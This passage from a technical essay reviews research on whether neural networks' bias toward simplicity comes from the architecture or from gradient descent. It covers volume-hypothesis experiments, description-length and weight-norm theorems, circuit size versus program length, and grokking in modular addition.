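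There are about 10³⁰ possible strings, but only 913 appeared in both samples. Those 913 made up 97.7 percent of the training runs and 99.96 percent of the Bayesian samples. For the most common functions, the two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88 percent for SGD and 1.61 percent for the Gaussian process. Convolutional networks, clothing images, film reviews and several variants of SGD gave similar results. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues concluded that the prior is the main source of the bias and that the training method has only a second-order effect.

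This agreement is less surprising than it looks against 10³⁰ possible strings, because only 5,051 of them contain two errors or fewer, and any method with an error rate near 2 percent will mostly produce those. The researchers found that errors on different images were roughly independent, so the agreement largely means that both methods tended to misclassify the same few images. The test can still distinguish between methods, as it did when they tried the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation to gradient descent in infinitely wide networks with tiny steps. Its error rate was 1.69 percent, between the other two, yet the functions it found covered only 66 percent of the SGD runs.

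A more serious weakness is that the evidence relies on a Gaussian process, which matches random networks exactly only at infinite width. Randomly sampling weights for real networks until they fitted 10,000 images would take far too long.

### Guess and check

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2022) drew actual network weights at random, on problems small enough to allow it. Their "guess and check" method draws every weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and stops at the first network that gets all the training examples right. The network had more than 10,000 weights and learned to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR10 images from 2 to 32 examples. Guess and check reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's, even though, according to slides from a talk on the work, such a network can fit its training images while misclassifying all 10,000 test images.

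Chiang and colleagues explained this with the *volume hypothesis*: among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up far more of weight space than those that don't. If so, gradient descent matters mainly because it is fast.

They rescaled the weights, sorted networks by loss and compared guess-and-check with SGD only at similar losses. According to the slides, SGD would do much better without this sorting, because most of the networks that guess-and-check finds have a higher loss.

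Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the apparent tie to the starting weights. Weights between −1 and 1 are much larger than usual starting weights, so they make the network's outputs large. Once every training image is on the right side of the boundary between classes, large outputs make the loss almost zero, so SGD practically stops while some images are still very close to the boundary. Guess and check is unaffected, because multiplying all the weights of a layer by a positive number doesn't change which class a ReLU network chooses.

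With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD from the large starting weights averaged 83.6 percent accuracy on new images, and guess and check averaged 82.8 percent. From standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 percent. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks that guess and check had found, it improved nearly all of them, although they already fitted the training data perfectly. In this setting, the solutions that generalize best are a small part of the solution space, but SGD finds them, so part of its bias comes from SGD itself.

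Making the networks wider improved SGD but barely changed guess and check. Adding layers hurt guess and check, and it also hurt SGD on the harder tasks. Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of width to SGD and the effect of depth to the architecture. They could not go beyond 32 training images, because the number of draws needed grows exponentially with the size of the training set. A network that answered at random would fit 32 yes-or-no labels about once in four billion tries.

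A theoretical result shows that neither side can be right about all networks. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorization, in which a simplified network has to reconstruct a table of numbers from a few measurements. Every row of the table is a mixture of a few basic rows. They proved that as certain networks get wider, guess and check gets worse until it does no better than drawing weights at random and ignoring the data, although earlier proofs show that gradient descent does well. But with more layers and suitably scaled weights, guess and check improves until it is perfect. The proof about width covers linear and tanh units, among others, but not the ReLU units used in most of the experiments.

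### Larger training sets

Guess and check is too slow for larger training sets, but physicists can estimate how many states of a system share a property without checking every state. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treated a network's weights like the particles in a molecular simulation and estimated the volume of weight settings for each combination of training loss and performance on new data. At low training loss, the networks that took up the most volume generally did better on new data than those SGD found. This supports the volume hypothesis and seems to contradict Peleg and Hein. However, the advantage was greater in narrow networks, and in one task it disappeared at a width of 1,000 units.

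Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggested that the two studies disagree because they used different amounts of data. To test sizes in between, they built networks in which nearly every weight is either +1 or −1. With N such weights there are exactly 2ᴺ networks, so volume becomes a matter of counting. Let g(A, Q) be the number of networks that get A training images and Q test images right. The networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights, so direct counting was out of the question, and the researchers used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics. It takes a random walk through the networks while keeping a running estimate of g:

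1. Start with the same estimate for every pair (A, Q).
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, here between three and nine, and measure the new pair (A′, Q′).
3. Move to the new network with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), and otherwise stay put.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current pair by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718.
5. Once all pairs have had roughly equal numbers of visits, replace f with its square root and reset the visit counts. Stop when f is almost exactly 1.

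At first, the walk often visits pairs that many networks share. These visits raise the estimates for those pairs, and step 3 then makes the walk avoid them. Once the walk visits all pairs about equally often, the estimates are proportional to the true counts. Pakman and colleagues split the range of accuracies between several walks that occasionally exchanged networks. The longest run took 645 hours.

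Among networks that classified every training image correctly, the counts peaked sharply at one test accuracy, so a network sampled at random would almost always have that accuracy. The researchers compared it with the test accuracy that gradient descent reached on the same binary networks, using training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes. Each cell below gives test accuracy in percent, first for random sampling and then for gradient descent.

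| Images | Training set | Base network | Deeper network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 / 58.7 | 29.5 / 55.2 | 30.9 / 59.5 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 / 83.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 | 68.7 / 84.1 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 / 88.5 | 72.9 / 85.5 | 77.1 / 89.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 / 58.8 | 32.4 / 53.6 | 33.4 / 61.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 / 76.5 | 61.5 / 72.8 | 62.0 / 77.5 |
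| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 / 76.4 | 65.6 / 71.0 | 68.1 / 79.6 |

Full-batch gradient descent led by 21 to 30 points with 30 training images and by 5 to 14 points with 600. Most of that drop came between 30 and 300 images, and for the deeper network on MNIST the lead then grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points. With small batches, the lead at 600 images was 7 to 12 points. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training method's bias dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture's bias takes over as data accumulate.

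Whether the advantage shrinks depends on how we measure it. A lead in percentage points must shrink as both methods approach 100 percent. With 30 training images from MNIST, random sampling with the base network made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. This ratio also rose for the other two networks on MNIST, but it fell for all three on the clothing images. In every column of the table, gradient descent with 300 images beat random sampling with 600, so at that size switching to gradient descent improved accuracy more than doubling the data did.

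Dataset size probably doesn't fully explain the conflict either. Yang and colleagues trained on sets of 40 to 2,500 examples, and their MNIST set had only 250 images, well within the range where Pakman and colleagues found gradient descent clearly ahead. Binary weights may account for some of the difference, because gradient descent needs small adjustments, which a weight limited to +1 or −1 doesn't directly allow. Pakman and colleagues say that their networks differ from ordinary ones and that they did not set out to model large-scale training. Their largest training set was about one percent of MNIST.

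### Volumes in larger networks

For networks of more realistic size, researchers can estimate the volume around one trained network at a time. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, report that solutions deliberately made to generalize badly occupy much smaller regions than the solutions training normally finds. That fits the volume hypothesis, but they add that the size of one region isn't conclusive, because many small regions can have more total volume than a few large ones.

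Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, also found smaller volumes around networks that had overfitted. They think the strongest version of the hypothesis, that training samples from P_B exactly, is probably false for real networks. They prefer a weaker version, in which training ends in a given low-loss region with probability roughly proportional to the region's size but doesn't sample fairly within it.

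Their estimates also show that a preference for large volumes guarantees little about size. The estimated chance of drawing Pythia 31M, a small language model, from its starting distribution is about one in 10 to the power of 360 million, even allowing for slight differences in behavior. Converted to a code length, as with the random networks in the previous section, that is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits for each of its 31 million parameters, more than the weights themselves take up. The method tends to underestimate volumes, so the true code is probably shorter, but this estimate does not support premise 3.

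The accuracy comparisons do not bear directly on premise 3 either, because none of them measured description length. They do show that when gradient descent departs from the prior, it is usually toward functions that do better on new inputs.

### Learning as two-part compression

Whichever source the bias has, one can ask what it favors when several solutions of different complexity are available. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, proposed that a trained network behaves as if it were sending the training labels to someone who already has the inputs, in as few bits as possible. The message has two parts. One describes a model p, at a cost of L(p) bits. The other corrects the model's predictions, at a cost of −log₂ p(y | x) bits for each label y. Some of this second cost is noise in the labels that no model can avoid. Without it, the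 expected cost for N examples is

L(p) + N × (excess bits per example).

The first term is paid once and the second grows with every example, so the best model depends on N.

Take an invented task with equally common yes and no answers and no noise. A shortcut, such as the background of a photograph, gives the right answer 89 percent of the time. It takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits per example to correct. A rule based on the object itself is always right but takes 1,600 bits. The two cost the same when

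100 + 0.5N = 1,600,

which gives N = 3,000. A lookup table is a third option, and it costs one bit per example.

| Examples | Lookup table (bits) | Shortcut (bits) | Rule (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 150 | 1,600 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,600 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,100 | 1,600 |

Below 200 examples, the table takes the fewest bits. From 200 to 3,000 the shortcut does, and after that the rule does. If the shortcut were less reliable, the rule would need fewer bits than the shortcut sooner. A shortcut that was right only 75 percent of the time would leave about 0.81 bits per example to encode, and the switch to the rule would come at about 1,850 examples.

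### Did trained networks switch where the theory said?

Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below five. In one version, the digit's color matched the label in three quarters of the images. Networks trained on few images relied on the color, and those trained on more relied on the shape. The colored-band experiments by Teney and colleagues had shown that a strong simplicity bias leads networks to such shortcuts. Here the same kind of network gave up the shortcut once there was enough data for the shortcut's errors to outweigh its simplicity.

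In another version, the shape was the simpler option. The researchers flipped 15 percent of the labels, so a network using shape alone could be right at most 85 percent of the time. They also added a column of black and white pixels to each image, drawn from 100 arbitrary patterns. For half of the patterns, one color stood for the upper digits, and for the other half, it stood for the lower digits. A network that memorized all the patterns could combine them with the color to predict every label, including the flipped ones. Networks trained on a moderate amount of data used the shape, but those trained on more data used the patterns and color.

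To predict the switching points, the researchers needed a value of L(p) for each kind of solution. To measure it for one feature, they scrambled all the others, trained networks on growing amounts of data and added up how many more bits each new label took to encode than the finished network would have needed. A feature that a network learns from few examples therefore gets a low L(p). Across tasks with different amounts of noise and different numbers of patterns, the predicted switching points were close to the observed ones, with a correlation of 0.976. The theory predicts abrupt switches, but the observed ones were gradual. The researchers suggest that networks use a mixture of both features near a switching point.

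This is a good result for such a simple theory, but L(p) measures how quickly networks of the same kind learn a feature on its own, not the length of a program in a code chosen independently of the network. The experiment shows that how fast networks learn each feature separately predicts which one they will use when both are present. It does not show whether features that are quick to learn also have short programs. The tests used only small perceptrons and artificial images, because each estimate of L(p) requires training many networks from scratch.

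The theory also can't be literally true of all training. With random yes-or-no labels, a table takes N bits, and so does guessing blindly and correcting the guesses. Perfect compression would therefore not favor the table, yet the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained stored nearly every random label. Ordinary training reduces the errors directly and includes no penalty on L(p), so any such penalty must come indirectly from the architecture and the way training moves through weight space. Marty and colleagues stopped training once progress had stalled and used a little weight decay, both of which may have kept their networks closer to the theory.

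### More data buys more complex solutions

If the two-part description length is even roughly right, simplicity bias puts no fixed limit on how complex a trained network becomes. Adding 1,500 bits to the network's description to save half a bit per example increases the total with 1,000 examples but reduces it with a million. Consistent with this, Scherlis and Belrose found that the description length of language models, by their measure, grew during training. So we can't assume that a size limit that holds for a network trained on a small dataset also holds for the same network trained on a larger one. A filter on description length like Altair's would need a cap that rises with the amount of data.

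Premise 3 still holds, because it compares the network with a table that also grows. In the invented example, the model that gives the shortest two-part code grows from 100 bits at 1,000 examples to 1,600 at 10,000, while the table grows from 1,000 bits to 10,000. A perfect two-part compressor never chooses a model longer than the table, because it could always use the table instead. As long as the data keep following patterns the model can express, the model's length eventually falls as a fraction of the table's.

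The extra bits don't have to encode a better rule. In the pixel-pattern task, more data moved networks from recognizing digits to recalling 100 arbitrary patterns, which is closer to using a lookup table. The switch still counted as compression because each stored pattern helped with many images. A network can thus become more accurate while relying more on stored entries, and still be much smaller than a table of its training answers, so growth in description length is no evidence for premise 5.

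## Does weight decay favor shorter programs?

Ordinary training does not explicitly penalize a network's description length, but it often includes weight decay. If networks with smaller weights tended to implement shorter programs, weight decay would push networks toward compact solutions, which would directly support premise 3.

With weight decay, each training step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, in addition to the usual correction. Here η is the step size and λ sets the strength of the decay. In plain gradient descent, this has the same effect as minimizing

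loss + (λ/2) Σ θᵢ²,

where the θᵢ are the weights. The sum is the square of the weights' *L2 norm*. A related penalty, L1, adds up the absolute values |θᵢ| and tends to push weights all the way to zero. Both are cases of ‖θ‖ₚᵖ = Σ |θᵢ|ᵖ, with p = 2 for weight decay and p = 1 for L1. Many current training methods apply the decay as a separate step, so the match with a penalty is only approximate.

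### Why a small weight can have a long description

Suppose someone writes down each weight to a precision of δ, using an efficient code for numbers that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If δ is much smaller than σ, a weight w takes about

log₂(σ√(2π)/δ) + w²/(2σ² ln 2) bits.

The second term grows with w², as the weight decay penalty does. The first term depends on the precision and is not part of the penalty. A weight specified to 30 decimal places takes about 90 more bits than one of similar size specified to three, but the two get practically the same penalty.

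Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, give an extreme example. The sum Σ (2sᵢ + 1)/4ⁱ encodes a string of bits s₁, s₂, s₃, … as a single number. The string 101 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64. Each further bit adds two binary digits to the number, but the number never reaches 1. A single weight could therefore store a million-bit string and still incur a smaller penalty than a weight of exactly 1.

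Lan and colleagues concede that gradient training would probably not find such precise weights. Real weights also have only 16 or 32 bits, and the capacity measurements on random text suggest that training leaves most of those bits unused. The loophole matters mainly for theory, because any proof that small weights imply short programs has to assume a limit on the weights' precision.

Weight decay can also work against a short program, since large weights can be easy to describe. Lan and colleagues built a small recurrent network, which reads a string one symbol at a time, to recognize some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. It counts up for each a and down for each b, and works at any length. Many of its weights are 127 or twice that, which keeps its internal switches fully on or off. The best of 3,360 trained networks had seen at most 21 a's in training and failed at 73.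 With an L2 penalty of strength 0.1, the lowest total loss near the perfect network was almost 900 times the lowest near the trained one. Part of this gap comes from the choice of 127. Using 40 instead would work as well in ordinary computer arithmetic and cut the penalty tenfold, but the penalty would still be far higher than the trained network's.

### Penalizing description length directly

Lan and colleagues measure description length by writing each weight as a fraction and counting the bits in its numerator and denominator. In this code, 0.1 is 1/10 and takes about 13 bits, while the smaller number 0.02234 is 1117/50,000 and takes 57. The perfect network scores better than the trained one by this measure.

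*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to six artificial languages. For each language, the experiment started with a network that predicts every next symbol with exactly the right probabilities. A genetic algorithm then randomly changed the networks' wiring and weights and kept the networks with the lowest sum of training loss and penalty. The table gives each network's size in bits and, after the search, the percentage by which its test loss exceeded the theoretical optimum.

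| Language | Perfect network | Description-length penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | 139 bits | 139 bits, 0.1% | 600 bits, 11.4% |
| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | 241 bits | 241 bits, 0.0% | 602 bits, 3.2% |
| Matched parentheses | 113 bits | 113 bits, 0.1% | 1,140 bits, 10.7% |
| Matched parentheses and brackets | 579 bits | 327 bits, 2.0% | 2,248 bits, 21.3% |
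| Nested sums | 967 bits | 431 bits, −0.4% | 1,200 bits, 1.4% |
| Fragment of English | 870 bits | 414 bits, 2.0% | 1,330 bits, 21.0% |

One value is slightly negative because the test set is finite. The smaller sizes in the third column are expected because the search minimized size, but the lower test losses are independent evidence. When the wiring was fixed and only the weights could change, networks with the description-length penalty stayed within 1 percent of the optimum on all six languages, whereas with L2 the gap reached 39 percent on the fragment of English.

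Gradient descent cannot minimize this description length, because the bit count jumps irregularly as a weight changes. Abudy and colleagues therefore ran gradient descent only with L1, L2 or no penalty, starting from perfect networks for three of the languages. All three methods made the networks worse. For matched parentheses, the description grew from 148 bits to 4,874 with L2 and to 4,876 without a penalty. So the growth came from gradient steps that turned round numbers into long decimals, many of whose digits may not matter. L2 did raise the test loss more, to 4.4 percent above the optimum, compared with 1.0 percent without a penalty. They tried only one penalty strength, λ = 1, and a weaker one might have done less damage.

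These experiments show that weight decay can prefer a worse and longer solution to a perfect short one, at least in very small networks.

### A case where the smallest norm does measure program length

In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Tiberiu Musat closes the precision loophole by allowing only weights that are multiples of a fixed number δ, up to a fixed maximum. His networks are *looped* transformers, which apply the same block of weights again and again and gain one position of working memory with each pass. They are *Turing-universal*, meaning that with enough passes they can run any program. For such networks, he proves that

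min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f) as K(f) → ∞.

The minimum is over all networks of this kind that compute the function f, whatever their size. K(f) is again Kolmogorov complexity, and "~" means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1. The result holds for every p ≥ 1, including the squared norm used in weight decay.

One half of the proof turns a network into a program:

1. Every nonzero weight adds at least δᵖ to ‖θ‖ₚᵖ. A network therefore has at most N = ‖θ‖ₚᵖ/δᵖ nonzero weights.
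2. A unit with no nonzero incoming weights does nothing, so we can delete it. At most about N units remain, and each weight matrix has at most about N rows and N columns.
3. For each matrix, list how many nonzero weights each row has, then the column of each one. A column number takes log₂ N bits. The row counts and the values of the weights add only a constant number of bits per unit of N.
4. Add a fixed program that reads this list and simulates the network.

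The resulting program has about N log₂ N bits, plus terms proportional to N. With N = 65,536 nonzero weights, for example, the column numbers take 16 bits each, about a million bits in all. Since K(f) is at most the length of this program, N must be at least about K(f)/log₂ K(f).

The other half packs a program into a network with few nonzero weights. It relies on the fact that the position of a weight carries information even when its value doesn't. There are 560 ways to place three identical nonzero weights in a 4 × 4 matrix, enough to store any 9-bit string. In a larger and emptier matrix, each weight has more possible positions and stores more bits. The construction goes as follows:

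1. Take the shortest program for f, of n bits. Choose a square matrix with about n/(log₂ n)² rows, and number the ways to place about n/log₂ n weights of size δ in it. Pick the pattern whose number encodes the program.
2. Add two pointers, one for the current row and one for the current column. At each pass of the loop, the network reads the entry where they meet and moves on to the next. This takes about 11 extra weights per row, a negligible share once n is large enough.
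3. Add a fixed set of weights that write these entries into working memory, decode them into the program and run it on the input.

The network then has about n/log₂ n nonzero weights, nearly all of size δ, which matches the lower limit from the first half.

Musat also applies this result to training with a penalty λ‖θ‖ₚᵖ. Suppose we measure the loss in bits and find the network that minimizes the loss plus this penalty. Let L be the shortest achievable two-part code length. If λ is close to (log₂ L)/δᵖ, the function this network computes has a total code length whose ratio to L approaches 1. A rough estimate of L is enough to choose λ. If L is a million bits, log₂ L is about 20, and an estimate ten times too high would only raise it to about 23. An ideal optimizer with a well-chosen penalty would thus behave like the two-part compressor that Marty and colleagues proposed as a description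 of trained networks.

### Conditions that ordinary training does not meet

The theorem describes the limit as programs grow longer, and convergence is slow. For a program of 2²⁰ (about a million) bits, the formula K/log₂ K gives about 52,000 nonzero weights, but the construction in the proof needs about 390,000, more than seven times as many. For a program of a trillion bits, it still needs about twice as many as the formula gives. The proof does not optimize the matrix size, so a better choice would narrow the gap, but for networks of realistic size the formula is at best a rough guide.

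The fixed grid of weight values also matters, because on it a small norm means few nonzero weights. Ordinary training uses floating-point numbers, which can be very small without being zero. A million weights of 0.001 have the same squared norm as a single weight of 1, so a network can have a small L2 norm and still have many nonzero weights to describe.

Finally, the theorem is about the best possible network, and training may stop far from it. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) show experimentally how far, though with a different penalty. They wanted a penalty on a transformer's weights that measures program length as closely as possible, and they first proved that such penalties exist. A transformer can simulate a general-purpose computer, with the program stored in learned tokens placed before the input, and one can choose a code for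 the weights that encodes this program in at most its own length plus a constant. As the transformer's time and memory grow, the shortest total code then comes within a constant of the best that any two-part code can achieve.

This version is no use for training, so they also built one that gradient descent can minimize. It gives weights a short description if they cluster tightly around a few shared values. They tested it on parity, using sequences longer than those in training to check whether the network had learned a general rule.

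| Starting weights | Training | Model cost (bits) | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss only | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | With description-length penalty | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | With description-length penalty | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The hand-built solution is about 3,000 times shorter and works on longer sequences, so it clearly scores better on the objective. Gradient descent from random weights did not find it. In a smaller test network, Shaw and colleagues traced the failure partly to the shared values, which had merged into one broad cluster. Parity is unusually hard for transformers, and other tasks may be easier. But if training can miss a solution this much shorter under a penalty designed to favor it, we can't assume that weight decay brings networks close to their minimum norm.

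### Does the result extend to random weights?

A theorem about the smallest norm concerns a single best setting of the weights, whereas the prior P(f) depends on how many settings give each function. Musat studied whether drawing small weights more often than large ones makes short programs more probable in looped networks, and got a mostly negative answer.

He considered ever larger networks whose weights are drawn independently from one distribution. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with a small norm falls to zero. If that number stays bounded, almost every network gives no output for any input. To produce output, a network needs a unit with both a nonzero incoming weight and a nonzero connection to the output, and a huge network with only a few nonzero weights rarely has one. For networks with a million weights, of which 100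 are nonzero on average, the proof shows that the chance of a network ever producing output is at most 2 percent.

A function's probability also can't fall exponentially with its minimum norm, because the probabilities would add up to infinity. The number of functions grows almost as fast as 2^K, while the norm grows only as K/log₂ K. Musat leaves open whether networks with an unlimited number of nonzero weights might favor short programs in some other way. The result does not contradict the bias that Mingard and colleagues measured in ordinary fixed-size networks, but it gives no reason to expect that bias to follow program length in looped networks.

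### Circuit size in networks without loops

Networks with a fixed number of layers cannot repeat a step as often as a program can, so program length is not the natural measure of their size. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) relates these networks to *circuits*, which are made of AND, OR and NOT gates connected without loops.

His result is about networks with residual connections, and it does not use the plain norm. Each weight counts in proportion to its effect on the output. In a simplified form, the measure is

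R = Σ |θᵢ| × (how strongly the output responds to a change in θᵢ).

If R is small, most connections can be removed. Keeping roughly R²/ε² of them is enough to stay within ε of the original output, however large the network is. For R = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 connections, and a circuit of about that size can approximate the network. Conversely, a residual network can simulate a circuit by using a minimum for each AND, a maximum for each OR and a sign change for each NOT.

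Minimizing the norm guarantees only that the circuit is no larger than about the square of the smallest possible size. If 1,000 gates are enough, the circuit could still have about a million. Jacot suspects that this worst case arises only for functions whose intermediate steps are very irregular. The theory also covers only functions that are hard to approximate, meaning that halving the error takes more than four times as many gates. He argues that language modeling easily meets this condition. Like Musat, he has not shown that training finds the minimum.

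### Compactness arguments with circuits

Premise 3 still holds if we measure circuit size instead of program length. Jacot counts at most (3T²)ᵀ circuits with T gates, so describing one takes no more than T log₂(3T²) bits. A circuit of 1,000 gates takes about 21,500 bits. A small circuit therefore always has a short description. By the same count, nearly all yes-or-no functions of 20-bit inputs need at least 33,000 gates, so one that needs far fewer must have some regularity. A small circuit is also better evidence about the mechanism than a short program, because a short program can print out an enormous table that a small circuit has no room for.

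The change weakens premise 5 more. A short program may run for many steps, and a circuit needs separate gates for each step. Jacot notes that the smallest circuit is a poor substitute for the shortest program when that program's running time is much greater than its length. Search is a typical case because it applies the same routine to one option after another.

A hypothetical task has 20-bit inputs and yes-or-no answers. One solution stores all 2²⁰ answers. The other considers 1,000 options and evaluates each with a routine of 10,000 gates.

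| Solution | As a program | As a circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Table of all answers | 1,050,000 bits | at most about 3 million gates |
| Search over 1,000 options | about 280,000 bits | about 10 million gates |

The search is a shorter program than the table because it contains the routine only once, but it is a larger circuit. Hubinger and colleagues expected pressure toward compact models to favor search. In a network without loops, pressure toward small circuits could instead favor the table, or a rule that needs little computation and avoids search.

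Shaw and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared codes for transformer weights. If all layers share the same weights, the number of bits it takes to store a program need not depend on how long the program runs. If each layer has its own weights and the code describes them separately, the number of bits grows with the number of layers, even when the extra layers only repeat a step.

A language model that writes out its reasoning is in between. It has a fixed number of layers, but it runs the same weights again for every token, and Musat cites proofs that this is enough to make transformers Turing-universal. Such a model could do a long search in its text while storing the search routine only once in its weights. Inferring planning from compactness is therefore more plausible for a model that reasons at length than for the same model answering in a single pass.

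## What does grokking show about the change from stored answers to computed ones?

Grokking lets researchers watch a single network change from storing answers to computing them, whereas random-label experiments compare networks that store answers with other networks that compute them. In grokking, the network fits its training data early but does no better than chance on new data. Long after its training accuracy has stopped improving, its accuracy on new data rises to nearly 100 percent. In the best-studied cases, the network has more than enough capacity to store all its training answers, so a lack of capacity can't explain the change.

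### The discovery

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the blanks of an operation table. Each example was an equation such as a ÷ b = c modulo 97, where numbers start again from 0 after 96. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it could learn how the numbers relate only from the equations.

In the best-known run, the network trained on half of the division equations modulo 97 and got nearly all of these right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half hardly rose above chance until about step 100,000 and was nearly perfect only after close to a million steps. The training answers come to about 31,000 bits, and the network had about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols. At the 0.785 bits per weight that Song and Ye measured in small transformers, the network could have stored about ten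 times as much.

The delay was longest when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalize. For one operation, when the training set contained about 25 to 30 percent of the table, removing 1 percent of the data raised the median training time by 40 to 50 percent. With much larger training sets, accuracy on the training equations and accuracy on new ones rose closer together.

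On some operations, networks never switched from stored answers to computed ones. With x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they memorized their training equations but still failed on the rest after the 100,000 steps allowed, even when they trained on 95 percent of the table. The formula is a very short program for the data, but training did not find it, just as it did not find the short solution for parity in the experiments of Shaw and colleagues.

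### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out from the weights what a network computes after grokking. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of all sums a + b modulo 113. The network turned out to add numbers by rotating points around circles. A case with seven numbers instead of 113 shows how this works. To compute 3 + 6 modulo 7, which is 2:

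1. Place each number on a circle, one seventh of a turn (51.4 degrees) after the previous one. This puts 3 at 154.3 degrees and 6 at 308.6. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are −0.901 and 0.434 for 3, and 0.623 and −0.782 for 6.
2. Combine them with the school formula cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. The result is (−0.901)(0.623) − (0.434)(−0.782), or about −0.22. The matching formula for the sine gives 0.97. These are the coordinates of the point at 102.9 degrees, where 2 is.
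3. Score every possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and this point.
4. Do the same with circles on which each number is two or three sevenths of a turn after the previous one, and add up the scores.

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seventh of a turn | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Two sevenths | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
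| Three sevenths | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

One circle is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but with 113 numbers the margin is tiny, because the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores 0.998. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles, with steps of 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a full turn. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no other answer scores more than about 2.6.

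The network uses the same position for the number 3 in every sum that contains a 3, and the same formulas for every pair of numbers. This is shared computation in the sense of step 4 of the compactness argument.

The evidence that the network works this way is unusually good. When Nanda and colleagues split the input encoding into waves of different frequencies, only six had noticeable strength, and later layers used five. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. The output layer used ten quantities from these units, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, and the formulas for adding angles accounted for 93 to 98 percent of the variation in each quantity.

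They also tested the effect of altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its outputs made its predictions much worse, while removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70 percent. When they deleted the ten quantities from the hidden layer, the network did worse than uniform guessing. So the network depends on the rotations, and everything else in its weights was slightly harmful.

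*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis to other operations, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts later findings that different training settings produce different mechanisms for the same sums. For instance, one-layer perceptrons used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, far more than transformers did. Someone who knew only that a network was compact and always right could not tell which of these mechanisms it used.

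### A gradual change behind a sudden jump

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for traces of it before accuracy on new sums improved, using two variants of the loss. *Restricted loss* keeps only the five frequencies in the network's outputs, so it is low if the rotations alone give good answers. *Excluded loss* removes those frequencies and uses only training examples, so it is low if the network can fit those examples without the rotations.

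| Phase | Epochs | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fell together |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while training and test loss stayed flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss dropped suddenly, and the weights shrank sharply |

The rise in excluded loss is the most informative of these changes because it reveals a shift that neither training nor test accuracy showed. The network had stored its training answers by epoch 1,400, but over the next 8,000 epochs it relied more and more on the rotations even for those answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* explains that accuracy on new sums stayed low because the remains of the stored answers interfered with the computed ones. Accuracy jumped when training removed those remains.

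The mix of stored answers and computed rule can therefore shift a long way before accuracy on new inputs does. This network failed on new inputs for thousands of epochs while it had most of a rule, so such failure is weak evidence that a network has no rule.

### Why would training replace answers that are already right?

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) note that the loss can still fall after every answer is right, because the network can score the right answer even further above the others. This takes larger weights, but weight decay pushes the weights back down. Together, these two pressures favor circuits (mechanisms inside the network) that produce high scores with a small weight norm. Varma and colleagues call such circuits *efficient*.

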